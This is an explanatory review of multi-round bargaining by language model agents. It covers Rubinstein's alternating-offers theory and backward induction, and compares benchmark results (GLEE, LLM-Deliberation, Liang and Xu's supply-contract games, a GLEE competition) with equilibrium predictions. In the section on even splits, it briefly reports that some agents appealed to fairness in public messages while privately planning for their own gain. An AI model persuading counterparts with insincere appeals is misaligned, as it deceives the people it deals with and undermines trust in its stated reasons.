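# How language model agents bargain in multi-round negotiations

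## What does a patient bargainer do in theory, and how are language models tested against it?

A language model agent is a language model that has a goal and makes offers, replies and decisions on its own. Since 2023, researchers have had such agents bargain with each other and with people over sums of money, second-hand goods and supply contracts, usually in several rounds. Companies have started to use them in real negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to settle small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, has an agent that haggles for individual sellers.

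Most of these negotiations have the same structure. Suppose a seller would part with a bicycle for anything above 200 dollars, and a buyer would pay anything up to 300. Those limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each still prefers a deal to no deal. The 100 dollars between them are the surplus, the total gain from a deal, which the two divide between them. Any price in the gap leaves both better off, so knowing that both want to gain isn't enough to predict the price. Since the early 1980s, economists' standard answer has been that the price depends on how much each side loses by waiting, and that the side that loses less gets more of the surplus. This answer appeals to researchers who study language models because it gives exact numbers in games simple enough to run thousands of times.

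### The alternating-offers game

The theoretical answer comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), which analyses a game where two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a split. Player 2 either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes her own proposal. They take turns until someone accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds.

Delay reduces the value of a payoff according to each player's discount factor, δ, which is the fraction of its value that the payoff keeps when it comes one round later. With a δ of 0.9, a share worth 50 now is worth 45 if it comes next round. In this literature, patience means only a high δ, and a player whose δ is near 1 loses little by waiting. An impatient player can still hold out, refusing offers for many rounds, but it loses more of the payoff's value by doing so.

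In Rubinstein's solution, a threat matters only if the player would actually carry it out. A player who would in fact accept less than 80 percent gains nothing by announcing that he never will. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best reply to the other's at every stage, including stages the game never reaches. A player's equilibrium share is what that player gets when both play this way.

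The share itself takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be what player 1 keeps when it is his turn to propose, and y what player 2 keeps when it is hers. Because there is no last round, the game looks the same each time a player's turn comes up, so x and y can stay the same throughout. Now suppose player 1 has just made an offer. If player 2 refuses, she will propose next and keep y, which is worth δ2·y to her today. She will take that much and refuse anything less. Player 1 has no reason to give her more, so he keeps the rest:

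x = 1 − δ2·y

The same reasoning holds when player 2 proposes, since player 1 will accept δ1·x:

y = 1 − δ1·x

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − δ2 + δ1·δ2·x, and therefore

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1·δ2)

Player 1 cannot do better by making an offer that he knows player 2 will refuse, because he would then get δ1·x one round later, which is worth only δ1²·x now. The algebra gives one equilibrium, and Rubinstein proved that both players' best replies can support no other division of the pie.

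| δ of player 1 (proposes first) | δ of player 2 | Share of player 1 | Share of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When the two players are equally patient, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + δ), and proposing first brings only a small advantage. An agent that always offers half, regardless of δ, therefore appears to follow the theory almost perfectly when both factors are 0.9. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.4, the same habit loses the patient player almost half the pie compared with the theoretical split.

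The last row of the table shows that only relative patience matters. Player 1 gets two thirds because player 2 loses twice as much per round, although both are patient, with discount factors of 0.99 for player 1 and 0.98 for player 2.

Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs a player a fixed sum rather than a fraction of the pie. Player 1 takes the whole pie if his cost per round is lower than player 2's. If it is higher, he gets only an amount equal to player 2's cost for one round.

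### Counting back from a last round

Experiments have a limited number of rounds, and a known last round changes the split that theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, Ochs and Roth (1989) had people play short games of this kind. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) used one of these games in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* to pit people against a language model. In that game, two players divide 100 points in at most three stages. Player 1 has a δ of 0.6 and proposes in stages 1 and 3. Player 2 has a δ of 0.4 and proposes in stage 2. If stage 3 ends without a deal, both get zero.

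The way to solve it is backward induction, which means starting at the end:

- In stage 3, player 2 gets nothing if she refuses, so she will accept next to nothing. Player 1 keeps 100.
- In stage 2, player 1 can get 100 by waiting one more stage, and that is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 to him. Player 2 has to offer him 60. She keeps 40.
- In stage 1, player 2 can get 40 by waiting, and that is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to her. Player 1 offers her 16 and keeps 84.

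So the equilibrium opening offer is 16 points out of 100, and player 2 should accept it immediately.

Player 1's best opening offer depends on the number of stages. With only two stages, player 2 would have the final say, and player 1 would have to offer 40. With four stages he should offer about 26, and with five about 20. As more stages are added, the offer settles at 21, which is what Rubinstein's formula gives for these discount factors. A computer program can easily calculate these offers. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (November 2026) describes one that works backward from the last round when it knows which round that is. Otherwise it starts from Rubinstein's share, with both discount factors reduced slightly for the risk that the game stops. The equilibrium share is therefore computed in code, outside the language model. Whether a language model does anything similar when given only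 the rules is an empirical question.

### Three predictions, and how people fare against them

The theory's central prediction is that a bargainer's terms should depend on its patience relative to the other side's. If one side's discount factor, δ, rises and everything else stays the same, that side should get more. Testing this requires at least two games with different discount factors.

When both sides know everything about the game, they should agree in the first round. Player 1 can work out what player 2 would accept, so he offers it, and she has nothing to gain by refusing. Two very patient players and two very impatient ones both settle immediately, but on different terms, so the number of rounds doesn't show how patient an agent is.

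Nobody should refuse an offer that is worth more than what waiting will bring. In the three-stage game, suppose player 1 opens by offering player 2 45 points. If she refuses, the most she could get in stage 2 is all 100 points, which would be worth 40 to her. Refusing 45 is therefore a mistake in money terms, whatever she believes about her opponent. Whether she should refuse a smaller offer depends on what she expects to get by waiting. But if she refuses 30 and then proposes to keep 60, her proposal is worth only 0.4 × 60 = 24 to her, less than the offer she refused. Experimenters call this a disadvantageous counteroffer, and they can identify it from her proposal without guessing what she expected.

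People do not bargain as the theory predicts. Ochs and Roth found that the equilibrium was a poor predictor of what their participants did. Whoever moved first had an advantage, but its size did not depend on what the theory predicted. Participants also made disadvantageous counteroffers often enough to show that they cared about something besides money. Zwick and Mak, in *Gaming with Fairness*, a survey of such experiments, point out that Ochs and Roth took this as evidence that people dislike being treated unfairly themselves, rather than that they try to be fair. Ochs and Roth also concluded that both sides look for the least the other will accept. Later laboratory work has given the theory little more support. Fu and colleagues mention a 2024 comparison of three ways to make delay costly, in which the number of rounds had no effect and the discount factors had small and mixed effects.

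The theory fit even less well in an older experiment by Weg and colleagues (1990), described by Zwick and Mak. People divided 60 Israeli shekels with no fixed last round, under discount factors of (0.90, 0.50), (0.67, 0.67) and (0.50, 0.90). In theory, the first mover should have received 91, 60 and 18 percent. The average final offers to the first mover ran in the opposite order and were highest when he was the less patient player. A model in which both players end up with equal money fitted the data well.

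People do sometimes use their bargaining power, however. Rapoport and colleagues (1990) used nearly the same design, but with a fixed cost per round instead of discounting. In this version, the theory predicts that the player with the lower cost takes almost everything, and participants did roughly that after some experience. Zwick and Mak suggest that people exploit some kinds of advantage more readily than others. This may be partly because a fixed cost is easier to see than a ratio of discount factors.

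Some evidence from outside the laboratory also supports the theory. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises a 2020 study of over 25 million negotiations on eBay's Best Offer platform, where buyers and sellers take turns making offers. More patient buyers got lower prices, and experienced players captured more of the surplus.

If a language model drifts toward an even split when the theory gives one side 90 percent, it fails by the theory's standard. This failure is not peculiar to language models, since people in laboratory experiments depart from the equilibrium in much the same direction.

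### When one side has a secret

Immediate agreement depends on full information, which most real haggling lacks. A seller seldom knows what the buyer would pay. When one side knows something the other does not, delay can make sense for both.

For example, a seller has an item that is worthless to him. The buyer values it at either 100 or 40, with equal chances, and only she knows which. The seller makes both offers in a two-round game, and both sides have a δ of 0.6. He could ask for 40 at once, which any buyer would accept, or he could open at 64. A buyer with a value of 40 refuses 64. A buyer with a value of 100 would gain 36 by accepting. If she waits for the price to drop to 40, she will gain 60 a round later, which is also worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 today, so she may as well accept now. The seller therefore learns from a refusal that the buyer's value is 40, and he lowers his price to 40. Opening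 at 64 earns him 0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 40 = 44 on average, more than the 40 he would get by asking for that at once. Half of the deals come a round late, even though neither side has made a mistake.

Economists call this screening, where the uninformed side uses an offer to sort the people it may be facing. The informed side can also use delay to show how much it values the item, which is called signalling. A buyer who says that the item is worth little to her proves nothing, since every buyer would say so. She is more believable if she turns down a decent price and waits, because she gives up less by waiting than a buyer with a high value would.

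Rubinstein's *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985) analyzes negotiations in which one player does not know how patient the other is. Player 2 is one of two types, one more patient than the other, and the division typically depends on player 1's initial belief about which type he faces. Player 2 can therefore benefit from looking patient.

Liang and Xu test language models in a game where a buyer knows the demand for a product and the seller does not, with up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. In equilibrium, these negotiations last 1.25 rounds on average. When the buyer opens, her offer reveals whether she expects high or low demand, and they settle at once. When the seller opens, a buyer who expects high demand accepts in the first round, and one who expects low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second. Private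 information therefore justifies only one extra round of bargaining, in a quarter of cases.

Testers have a harder time marking a refusal right or wrong when the bargainers' reservation prices are hidden. A second round means someone made an error if the game has full information, but it may be sensible in a price negotiation with hidden reservation prices. Judging how much delay is sensible requires working out the equilibrium for that particular game.

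### Games with stated discount factors

The tests closest to Rubinstein's theory write the discount factors into the prompt. Liang and Xu use four pairs, with the buyer's factor first: (0.9, 0.9), (0.7, 0.9), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.4). They tell each agent both factors, the costs, the retail price and the round limit, but not what to offer. Their games test whether a model can turn known rules into sensible moves, not whether it can find out how patient the other side is.

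The largest collection of such games is in *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a common framework for two-player economic games in which the players can talk. Its bargaining games are versions of Rubinstein's game in which the experimenter decides whether the players know each other's discount factors, whether they know when the game ends, and whether they may attach messages to their offers. Including two other families of games, on prices and persuasion, the collection holds more than 80,000 games between 13 models.

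Shapira and colleagues score outcomes on efficiency and fairness, but neither measure shows whether a player bargains according to patience. Efficiency is the sum of the two discounted payoffs, so any deal in the first round gets full marks however the players divide the money. Fairness is closeness to an even split. Two agents that played Rubinstein's solution with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4 would score as perfectly efficient and very unfair, while two that split the money evenly without looking at the factors would get full marks on both. To tell whether a player bargains according to patience, one has to look at the shares in each game.

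Researchers can also ask a model to solve a bargaining game instead of playing it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, wanted to use language models as equilibrium solvers, so they first tested several on standard problems with known answers. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 passed. Solving a game on request is a different task from playing it against an opponent who replies, so passing such a test is only weak evidence of how the same model would bargain.

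### Price haggling

In a second large group of tests, a buyer and a seller negotiate a price over several rounds. Each has a reservation price, often private, and in any round either may make a concession by moving from their last offer toward the other side's position. These tests resemble ordinary commerce more than pie-division tests do, and they are easy to set up.

Many of these games, however, do not penalize delay. Liang and Xu point out that without discounting, the theory of alternating offers no longer predicts a single division of the surplus. An even split is then hard to fault. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which is based on a few conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet rather than the sequence of offers, gives equal shares to two sides that are in the same position if talks fail. Haggling games can still show whether an agent closes deals, whether it accepts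 a price beyond its own limit, and how its offers move, but they cannot show that it fails to bargain like a patient player unless the rules make delay matter.

A related problem with much of the work from 2023 and 2024 is that every team built its own game. Davidson and colleagues (2024) made a benchmark of adjustable difficulty in which two agents negotiate. Xia and colleagues (2024) ran their own bargaining tests. Shapira and colleagues, who list Xia's paper among the work they build on, complain that such studies differ so much in assumptions and scoring that it is hard to compare their results. They created GLEE to address this.

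### Cases with many issues and many parties

In 2023, Abdelnabi and colleagues produced LLM-Deliberation, one of the best-known early benchmarks, and modeled it on exercises used to teach negotiation. Six parties negotiate over a construction project with five open issues, such as the height of a tower. Each party has a secret score sheet, which gives any deal up to 100 points, and a minimum score it must reach. One party proposes a deal, the parties then make proposals in random order for 24 rounds, and the opening party proposes the final deal. That deal counts as a success if at least five of the six parties, including the two with a veto, reach their minimum. Of the 720 possible deals in the basic game, 55 meet this standard and 12 satisfy all six parties.

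GPT-4 reached an acceptable deal in 81 percent of its games and a unanimous one in 33 percent, compared with 20 and 8 percent for GPT-3.5. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are best read as a record of how models performed at the time.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran the benchmark again on a wider range of models. Larger models again did better, and two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 95 and 90 percent of the basic games. But the order of the models changed from game to game. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80 percent of the basic games but in none of the runs of another game from the same benchmark, where GPT-4 had scored 86 percent. Qwen2.5-72B got 85 percent on the basic game and 30 percent on a third.

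The prompt mattered as much as the game, at least for some models. The original prompts lead an agent through several steps, such as reviewing earlier deals, working out what the others want and planning ahead. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all sixteen combinations of four such steps. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5 to 65 percent across them, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80 and 95 percent. The gap between the two models ranged from 20 to 85 percentage points, depending on the prompt.

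Some of this variation is noise, because each figure comes from only 20 games. At that sample size, a rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 11 points, so differences of 5 or 10 points are not meaningful. The difference between 5 and 65 percent (one game versus thirteen) is too large to be noise.

The team also found that when a model broke the formatting rules, the original code could pass its private notes to the other parties. This bug, rather than any choice by the agents, caused most of the "leaks" of secret scores in the new runs. Another bug inflated success rates by letting an earlier offer stand in for a missing final one. A simple mechanical procedure, in which each party in turn adjusts the current deal until it reaches its own minimum, got unanimous deals in 47 percent of basic games, compared with GPT-4's earlier 33 percent.

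One original finding held up well in the reproduction: agents told to be greedy act greedily, and this can prevent a deal. When the first party was greedy, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81 to 27 percent in the original study, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 85 to 50 percent in the reproduction. When the greedy party had no veto, GPT-4 reached fewer deals than before, but the two newly tested models reached more. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) treats the reproduction as a warning for the whole field, so it runs its own protocol on two different models.

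A more basic limit of this benchmark is that it doesn't penalize delay within its 24 rounds, so a patient and an impatient agent would have no reason to behave differently. It has no discount factor and no equilibrium share to compare results with, and its headline score measures whether the parties reached a deal, not which party did better. It is still a useful test of coordination among parties with partly opposed interests.

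### Play against people, and trade on someone's behalf

When two copies of a model, or two different models, bargain, their habits may offset or reinforce each other. Games against people show how the agents do against a counterpart with different habits. GLEE has an interface in which a person plays one role and a model plays the other. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses a version of the GLEE data whose bargaining games contain 1,788 human decisions to accept or refuse an offer. Participants saw the discount factor described as "inflation", so they may have understood the game slightly differently from a theorist.

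In the most realistic tests, an agent trades for a principal, the person or firm it represents. In Project Deal, a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, employees let agents running on its Claude models buy and sell their real belongings in a marketplace, and no human approved the individual moves. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) ran a competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents, which then conducted 182,812 negotiations. These settings come closest to how firms will use such agents, but they are also the hardest to compare with theory because nobody has specified how much each principal loses by waiting.

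### What a discount factor in a prompt means

In Rubinstein's theory, the discount factor δ describes a real loss from delay. Delay can also cause a real loss in the laboratory. Fu and colleagues paid human participants 40 yen per point, so those who let the points shrink earned less money. A language model loses nothing when a round passes. A discount factor in its prompt is an instruction about how to score outcomes, and the model may follow it, get the arithmetic wrong or ignore it. If an agent splits the pie evenly despite factors of 0.9 and 0.4, it has failed to use the factors, which does not show that it is impatient.

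Liang and Xu distinguish strategic patience, the δ that the prompt gives the agent, from economic patience, the principal's actual cost of delay. Classical theory uses one number for both because a round of bargaining takes up real time. Between two language models, a round takes seconds, and the delay in a purchase comes from human review and approval. So a firm that loses a lot by waiting can still deploy an agent instructed to bargain as if the firm lost very little.

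Liang and Xu treat the losses from delay in their games as a stress test, not as an estimate of anyone's real time preference. When they ask which δ a firm should write into the prompt, they score the deals using the firm's own cost of waiting.

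## Do models divide the gains by patience, or down the middle?

Language model agents give the more patient side better terms when the gap in patience is large, but much less so than the theory of alternating offers predicts. When the equilibrium gives one side about nine tenths of the gains, the agents settle much closer to an even split. A smaller gap in patience may not change the terms at all.

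### A supply contract with a known equilibrium

Liang and Xu published the most direct test in July 2026. It uses a game that the economists Feng, Lai and Lu solved in 2015. A seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit. A buyer resells it to consumers for 60 dollars a unit, but has to order before she knows how many they will want. The buyer and seller negotiate the order quantity q and the total payment T. Consumers want 80 units on average if demand is high and 40 if it is low, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The buyer knows whether demand is high or low, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

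seller's profit = T − 30·q

buyer's profit = 60 × expected sales − T

The payment cancels out when the two profits are added, so the surplus depends only on the quantity ordered. It is largest when the buyer orders the average demand. When demand is high, a buyer who orders 80 units sells about 76 of them on average, for about $4,560. Making the 80 units costs $2,400, so the two sides have about $2,160 to divide. When demand is low, they have about $960.

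The prompt tells each agent to maximize its own discounted profit and never accept a loss. The agents can attach messages to their offers. If they fail to agree, they get nothing.

Liang and Xu used three models from each of three companies:

- OpenAI: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini
- Google: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- Alibaba: Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B

Each of the nine models first bargained with a copy of itself under 16 conditions, which combined two levels of demand, two choices of who opens and four pairs of discount factors. Each model played 15 games per condition, for a total of 2,160 games of self-play. In another 1,920 games, different models faced each other. The remaining 5,760 games varied one feature of the setup, such as the retail price, the amount of reasoning or whether the agents could send messages, bringing the total to 9,840.

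The benchmark is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends the subgame-perfect equilibrium to games where one side has a secret and the other updates its beliefs from the offers it sees. Feng and colleagues derived this equilibrium for games in which the seller makes the first offer. Liang and Xu derived it for games in which the buyer does, then calculated the equilibrium for every condition. They could then compare the buyer's exact equilibrium share with the share the buyer's agent obtained.

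### How the agents divided the surplus

These are the average shares in self-play:

| δ of buyer | δ of seller | Buyer's equilibrium share | Share the buyers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% |

The buyer's equilibrium share rises by 78 percentage points from her worst condition to her best. The share the agents gave her rose by 31 points, about two fifths as much. In a high-demand contract, shifting the advantage in patience from the seller to the buyer would lower the equilibrium price from about $53 per unit to $32. The agents' average price fell from $46 to $38.

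The second row is the strongest evidence against the idea that agents divide the gains by patience. When the buyer's δ drops from 0.9 to 0.7, her equilibrium share falls by half, but the agents' division did not visibly change, even though both numbers were in the prompt. The agents did react to a δ of 0.4.

In the first row the agents are almost exactly right, but with equal discount factors, so is any agent that always settles for half.

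The same pattern appeared when different models faced each other. When the flagship models of the three companies played one another, buyers averaged 46 percent of the gains against a patient seller and 81 percent against an impatient one. In games pairing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, the figures were about 26 and 67 percent. These differences of 35 and about 41 points are roughly half of the predicted 78.

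Liang and Xu call this a compression toward equal division, a description that fits the averages better than it fits individual games. Within each condition, the buyer's share had a standard deviation of 30 to 37 points, so many deals were far from even. Some models were also far from even on average. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91 percent of the surplus from Qwen3-Max sellers across all four pairs of discount factors, while GPT-5.2 buyers took 38 percent from GPT-5.2 sellers. Averaging over models that lean in opposite directions gives a number near the middle even if few of them aim for an equal split. All nine models respond weakly to patience. A preference for equal shares may explain this, but other fixed habits would produce similar averages.

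The prompt may have contributed too. Both agents read in it that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder. That is true in Rubinstein's game when the players are equally patient, but it is false when a buyer with a δ of 0.4 makes an offer to a seller with a δ of 0.9, since the buyer's equilibrium share is then only 16 percent. An impatient buyer who believed the prompt would ask for more than half. The agents don't seem to have relied on this claim heavily, because buyers got 54.1 percent when they opened and 52.8 percent when the seller did. Still, a prompt without that line would give a cleaner test.

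A larger share is also not always better if it comes later. The shares in the table are not adjusted for delay, and the agents took about three rounds to agree. For a buyer with a δ of 0.4, profit in the third round is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of its face value. A 40 percent share in that round is therefore worth about 6 percent of the surplus, less than half the value of a 13 percent share in the first round.

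### How much of the variation patience explains

Liang and Xu also report that patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share, but their regression explained only 15.4 percent of the total variation. They fitted it to the 1,998 self-play deals in which neither side made a loss, using four variables: the pair of discount factors, the level of demand, who opened, and whether the model was its company's flagship, mid-range or baseline model.

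They then used a Shapley decomposition to split the regression's fit among the factors, averaging what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could enter. Patience accounted for 13.8 of the 15.4 points, which is the 90 percent figure. Model class accounted for 1.3, demand level for 0.3, and the opener for almost nothing.

Patience matters far more than the other three factors, but about 85 percent of the variation comes from something else. Some of it is chance, because the models ran at a setting where the same prompt produces different answers each time. Some comes from differences between models, since the regression doesn't include which company made each one. If all the agents had played the equilibrium, the discount factors would have explained nearly all of the variation.

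A firm with a patient agent should therefore expect better terms on average over many contracts, but the agent's δ is a weak predictor of how any one negotiation will end.

### Older models in GLEE

Shapira and colleagues cover a wider range of discount factors in GLEE, with older models. Each player's δ is 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1, and the pot is 100, 10,000 or 1 million dollars. The game ends after 12 rounds or at a point that the players don't know. Combined with the options for information and messages, these settings make 384 versions of the bargaining game. About 33,700 of the 80,000 games in the current collection are bargaining games.

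The grid contains many extreme cases. If one player has a δ of 1, the other has less, and there is no last round, then Rubinstein's formula gives everything to the first. This applies to 6 of the 16 pairs. (When both have a δ of 1, the formula gives no answer.)

Shapira and colleagues' discussion of their results is mostly about information and messages, not patience. Their fairness scores nevertheless allow a rough check. If p is the share of the player who moves first, the score is:

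fairness = 1 − 4·(p − ½)²

An even split scores 1 and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. Under Rubinstein's formula, the 15 pairs with a definite answer would average about 0.51. In the first release of GLEE, which used four small models from 2024, the averages for models and roles ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. The games were therefore much more even than the formula predicts. The comparison is loose because some of these games had a known last round or hidden discount factors, and a game without a deal counts as perfectly fair.

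A score of 0.91 corresponds to a split of 65 to 35, and 0.76 to about 75 to 25, so the scores don't mean that most games ended at exactly half. Shapira and colleagues found that the rules of the game and the identities of the players together explained only 28 percent of the variation in fairness.

A sample game in the same work shows why a tester has to check when the game ends. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have ten rounds to divide 1,000 dollars. Alice loses nothing by waiting, while Bob loses 10 percent a round. Alice asks for 900 dollars, Bob refuses and proposes 500 each, and Alice accepts. She is right to accept, because Bob makes the offer in the tenth and last round. Working backward from that round, Alice's equilibrium share is 410 dollars at the start, and by the time of Bob's counteroffer she should accept anything above 344. If the game had no last round, her equilibrium share would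 be the full 1,000 dollars, and 500 would be too little.

### The least that agents will accept

The final division depends on the habits of both parties. A party's refusals are better evidence of its own habits, because they show the smallest share it will accept. The best data on refusals come from a 2026 competition built on GLEE, where entrants' agents played for several weeks against a pool of people, other entrants' agents and programs run by the organizers. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* analyses the games of one entry, a program that follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model while playing.

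Its makers, Srivastava and Aqlan, assumed that each opponent has one threshold per game and accepts any offer above it. An opponent that refuses 0.40 of the pot and later accepts 0.50 would then have a threshold between the two. They used many such intervals to estimate how the typical threshold depends on the opponent's discount factor and on the rules of the game. The assumption held for 93 percent of the 19,454 opponents that both accepted and refused at least one offer.

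In GLEE, games with a known end last twelve rounds, so the theoretical thresholds can be found by working backward from round 12. For example, an agent with a δ of 0.8 might move second against an opponent with a δ of 0.95. The agent makes the offer in round 12, so it can keep everything. In round 11 it should therefore accept 0.80, which leaves its opponent 0.20. In round 10 it has to offer 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 and keeps 0.81. By the same steps, it keeps 0.67 in round 8, 0.56 in round 6, 0.47 in round 4 and 0.41 in round 2, so in round 1 it should accept anything above 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.33. If the agent's δ were 1, it would lose nothing by waiting for round 12, so it should refuse anything short of the whole pot.

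An agent that moves first is in a much weaker position because its opponent makes the last offer. The table compares the theoretical threshold for the first offer an agent receives with the median that Srivastava and Aqlan estimated for opponents identified as AI agents, in games with messages.

| Agent's position | Agent's δ | Threshold in theory | Estimated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves second | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.55–0.56 |
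| Moves second | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.31–0.32 |
| Moves first | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.51–0.52 |
| Moves first | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Patient agents demand more, but when they move second, their threshold rises by only 24 points between a δ of 0.8 and a δ of 1, compared with 67 in theory. The impatient agent in the second row appears almost perfectly rational partly because the comparison uses first offers. Its theoretical threshold rises in later rounds, reaching 0.80 in round 11, while the estimate is a single number for the whole game.

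When agents move first, patience raises their thresholds by about 23 points, more than the 10 points predicted in theory, so they don't always react too little to patience. They react by about the same amount in both positions, although the theory predicts very different reactions. In theory, having the last word should raise a fully patient agent's threshold from 0.23 to 1.00, but it raised the estimate by about 4 points.

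The first version of Srivastava and Aqlan's entry followed the theory and offered its opponent more than half whenever the opponent would have the last word. They describe these offers as their largest design error, because past games showed that many players would have settled for half.

These thresholds reflect the agents' code and fixed rules as well as their language models. The agent that ranked first in the competition, described in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026), makes each decision with local code in under a millisecond. Its makers used GPT-5.5 to revise that code between games. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) describes five agents that combine fixed economic rules with moves suggested by Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the pull toward an equal split is also deliberate. Arnold (2026),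 in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, used Rubinstein's formula to calculate offers but limited shares to between 30 and 70 percent, because the formula gives everything or nothing when a discount factor is close to 1. The competition is good evidence of how agents in use behave, but weaker evidence of what a language model does when given only the rules of the game.

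### Offers of exactly half

In the competition, agents accepted offers of 50 percent much more often than offers of 48 percent, although the difference would matter only slightly to an agent that cared only about money. For 45 hours in August, Srivastava and Aqlan ran one copy of their program that always opened by offering half, alongside two copies that kept the usual rules. In games where the players knew neither each other's discount factors nor the last round, opponents accepted 774 of 934 opening offers of exactly half (83 percent) and 954 of 1,570 offers of 48 percent (61 percent).

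With this many offers, chance can't explain a gap of 22 points. The true gap may be somewhat larger or smaller because the copies didn't meet exactly the same opponents. But a smooth threshold is unlikely to produce such a jump over two percent of the pot, and this jump makes the estimates above least reliable just below half. Many opponents evidently treated an even split as special. The data don't show whether a language model chose to accept it or a programmer had written a rule to do so.

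### Is an even split a mistake?

An even split is close to the equilibrium when both players are equally patient, so it can count as an error only when one side has an advantage, either greater patience or the last offer, and fails to use it.

Poor arithmetic is one possible cause. In Fu and colleagues' three-stage game, GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points, where the equilibrium offer is 16. But some reasoning models can solve standard bargaining problems when asked, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, stronger models and longer reasoning should bring the division closer to the equilibrium. In Liang and Xu's games, stronger models clearly came closer only when a patient buyer faced an impatient seller. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason left the buyer's average share unchanged, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The buyer's share could have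 moved toward equilibrium in every condition, rising in some and falling in others, without changing the average.

The models might instead follow a norm of equal sharing that they learned from human text. People often meet in the middle. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human bargainers with a range of $225,000 to $235,000 reliably settled around $230,000, even when they could exchange only numbers. But they lost nothing by waiting, so the midpoint was also a reasonable solution in theory. On eBay, where bargainers do lose by waiting, more patient buyers paid less, so human bargaining doesn't always lead to equal shares.

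Liang and Xu's agents also talked about fairness, but a language model that classified their messages and private reasoning found that some appealed to fairness in public while planning for their own gain. When the researchers removed messages, the buyer's average share hardly changed. Agents in these games may talk about fairness partly to persuade each other. Qwen3-Max sellers also left 91 percent of the surplus to the buyer, which is hard to reconcile with a strong norm of equal sharing.

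An even offer can also be a sensible reply to opponents who expect one. At the acceptance rates above, a proposer who offers 0.50 has an 83 percent chance of keeping half the pot, which is worth 0.41 on average. One who offers 0.48 has a 61 percent chance of keeping 0.52, which is worth 0.32. The lower offer is better only if the proposer can still expect about 0.45 of the pot, in today's value, after a refusal. Against this population, a purely selfish agent would often do well to offer half.

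A good offer to these opponents should still vary with their patience, but over a much narrower range than in the equilibrium. According to the estimated thresholds, between 80 and 90 percent of second movers with a δ of 0.8 would accept 0.40 in a game with known discount factors. Offering them half would give away another tenth of the pot and make acceptance only modestly more likely. Fully patient second movers would refuse an offer of half more often than not.

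The competition results are consistent with this. The copy that always opened with an even split did worse than the two normal copies, losing about 2.4 percentile points per game. The competition scores each game by how its payoff ranks among earlier payoffs in the same position. That copy also accepted low offers earlier than the others, so its opening offers may not account for the whole loss.

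Srivastava and Aqlan then replayed 4,000 games from each of three periods against simulated versions of the same opponents. A program that only proposed or accepted even splits scored about 14 percentile points below their final program, and one that followed only the equilibrium scored about 25 points below it. These gaps are probably too large, because the replay roughly doubled the loss they had measured in live play. In the replays where the records fixed every opponent move, the two simple strategies did about equally badly.

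The final program usually asked for between 52 and 80 percent of the pot. It started near what the most successful tenth of earlier players had earned in the same position, then lowered its demands each round. It opened with an even split only in the kinds of games where that had worked. Arnold reports the same difficulty with a different design, in which theoretically optimal strategies often lost money against live opponents who did not bargain as the theory assumes.

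## Do models concede too early, or hold out too long?

Many agents do both in the same negotiation. They take more rounds to agree than theory predicts, but some of them have given up most of the surplus by the time they agree. Both can happen because an agent can negotiate for a long time without bargaining hard. For example, a seller who comes down to her reservation price in ten small steps negotiates for ten rounds and gets none of the surplus.

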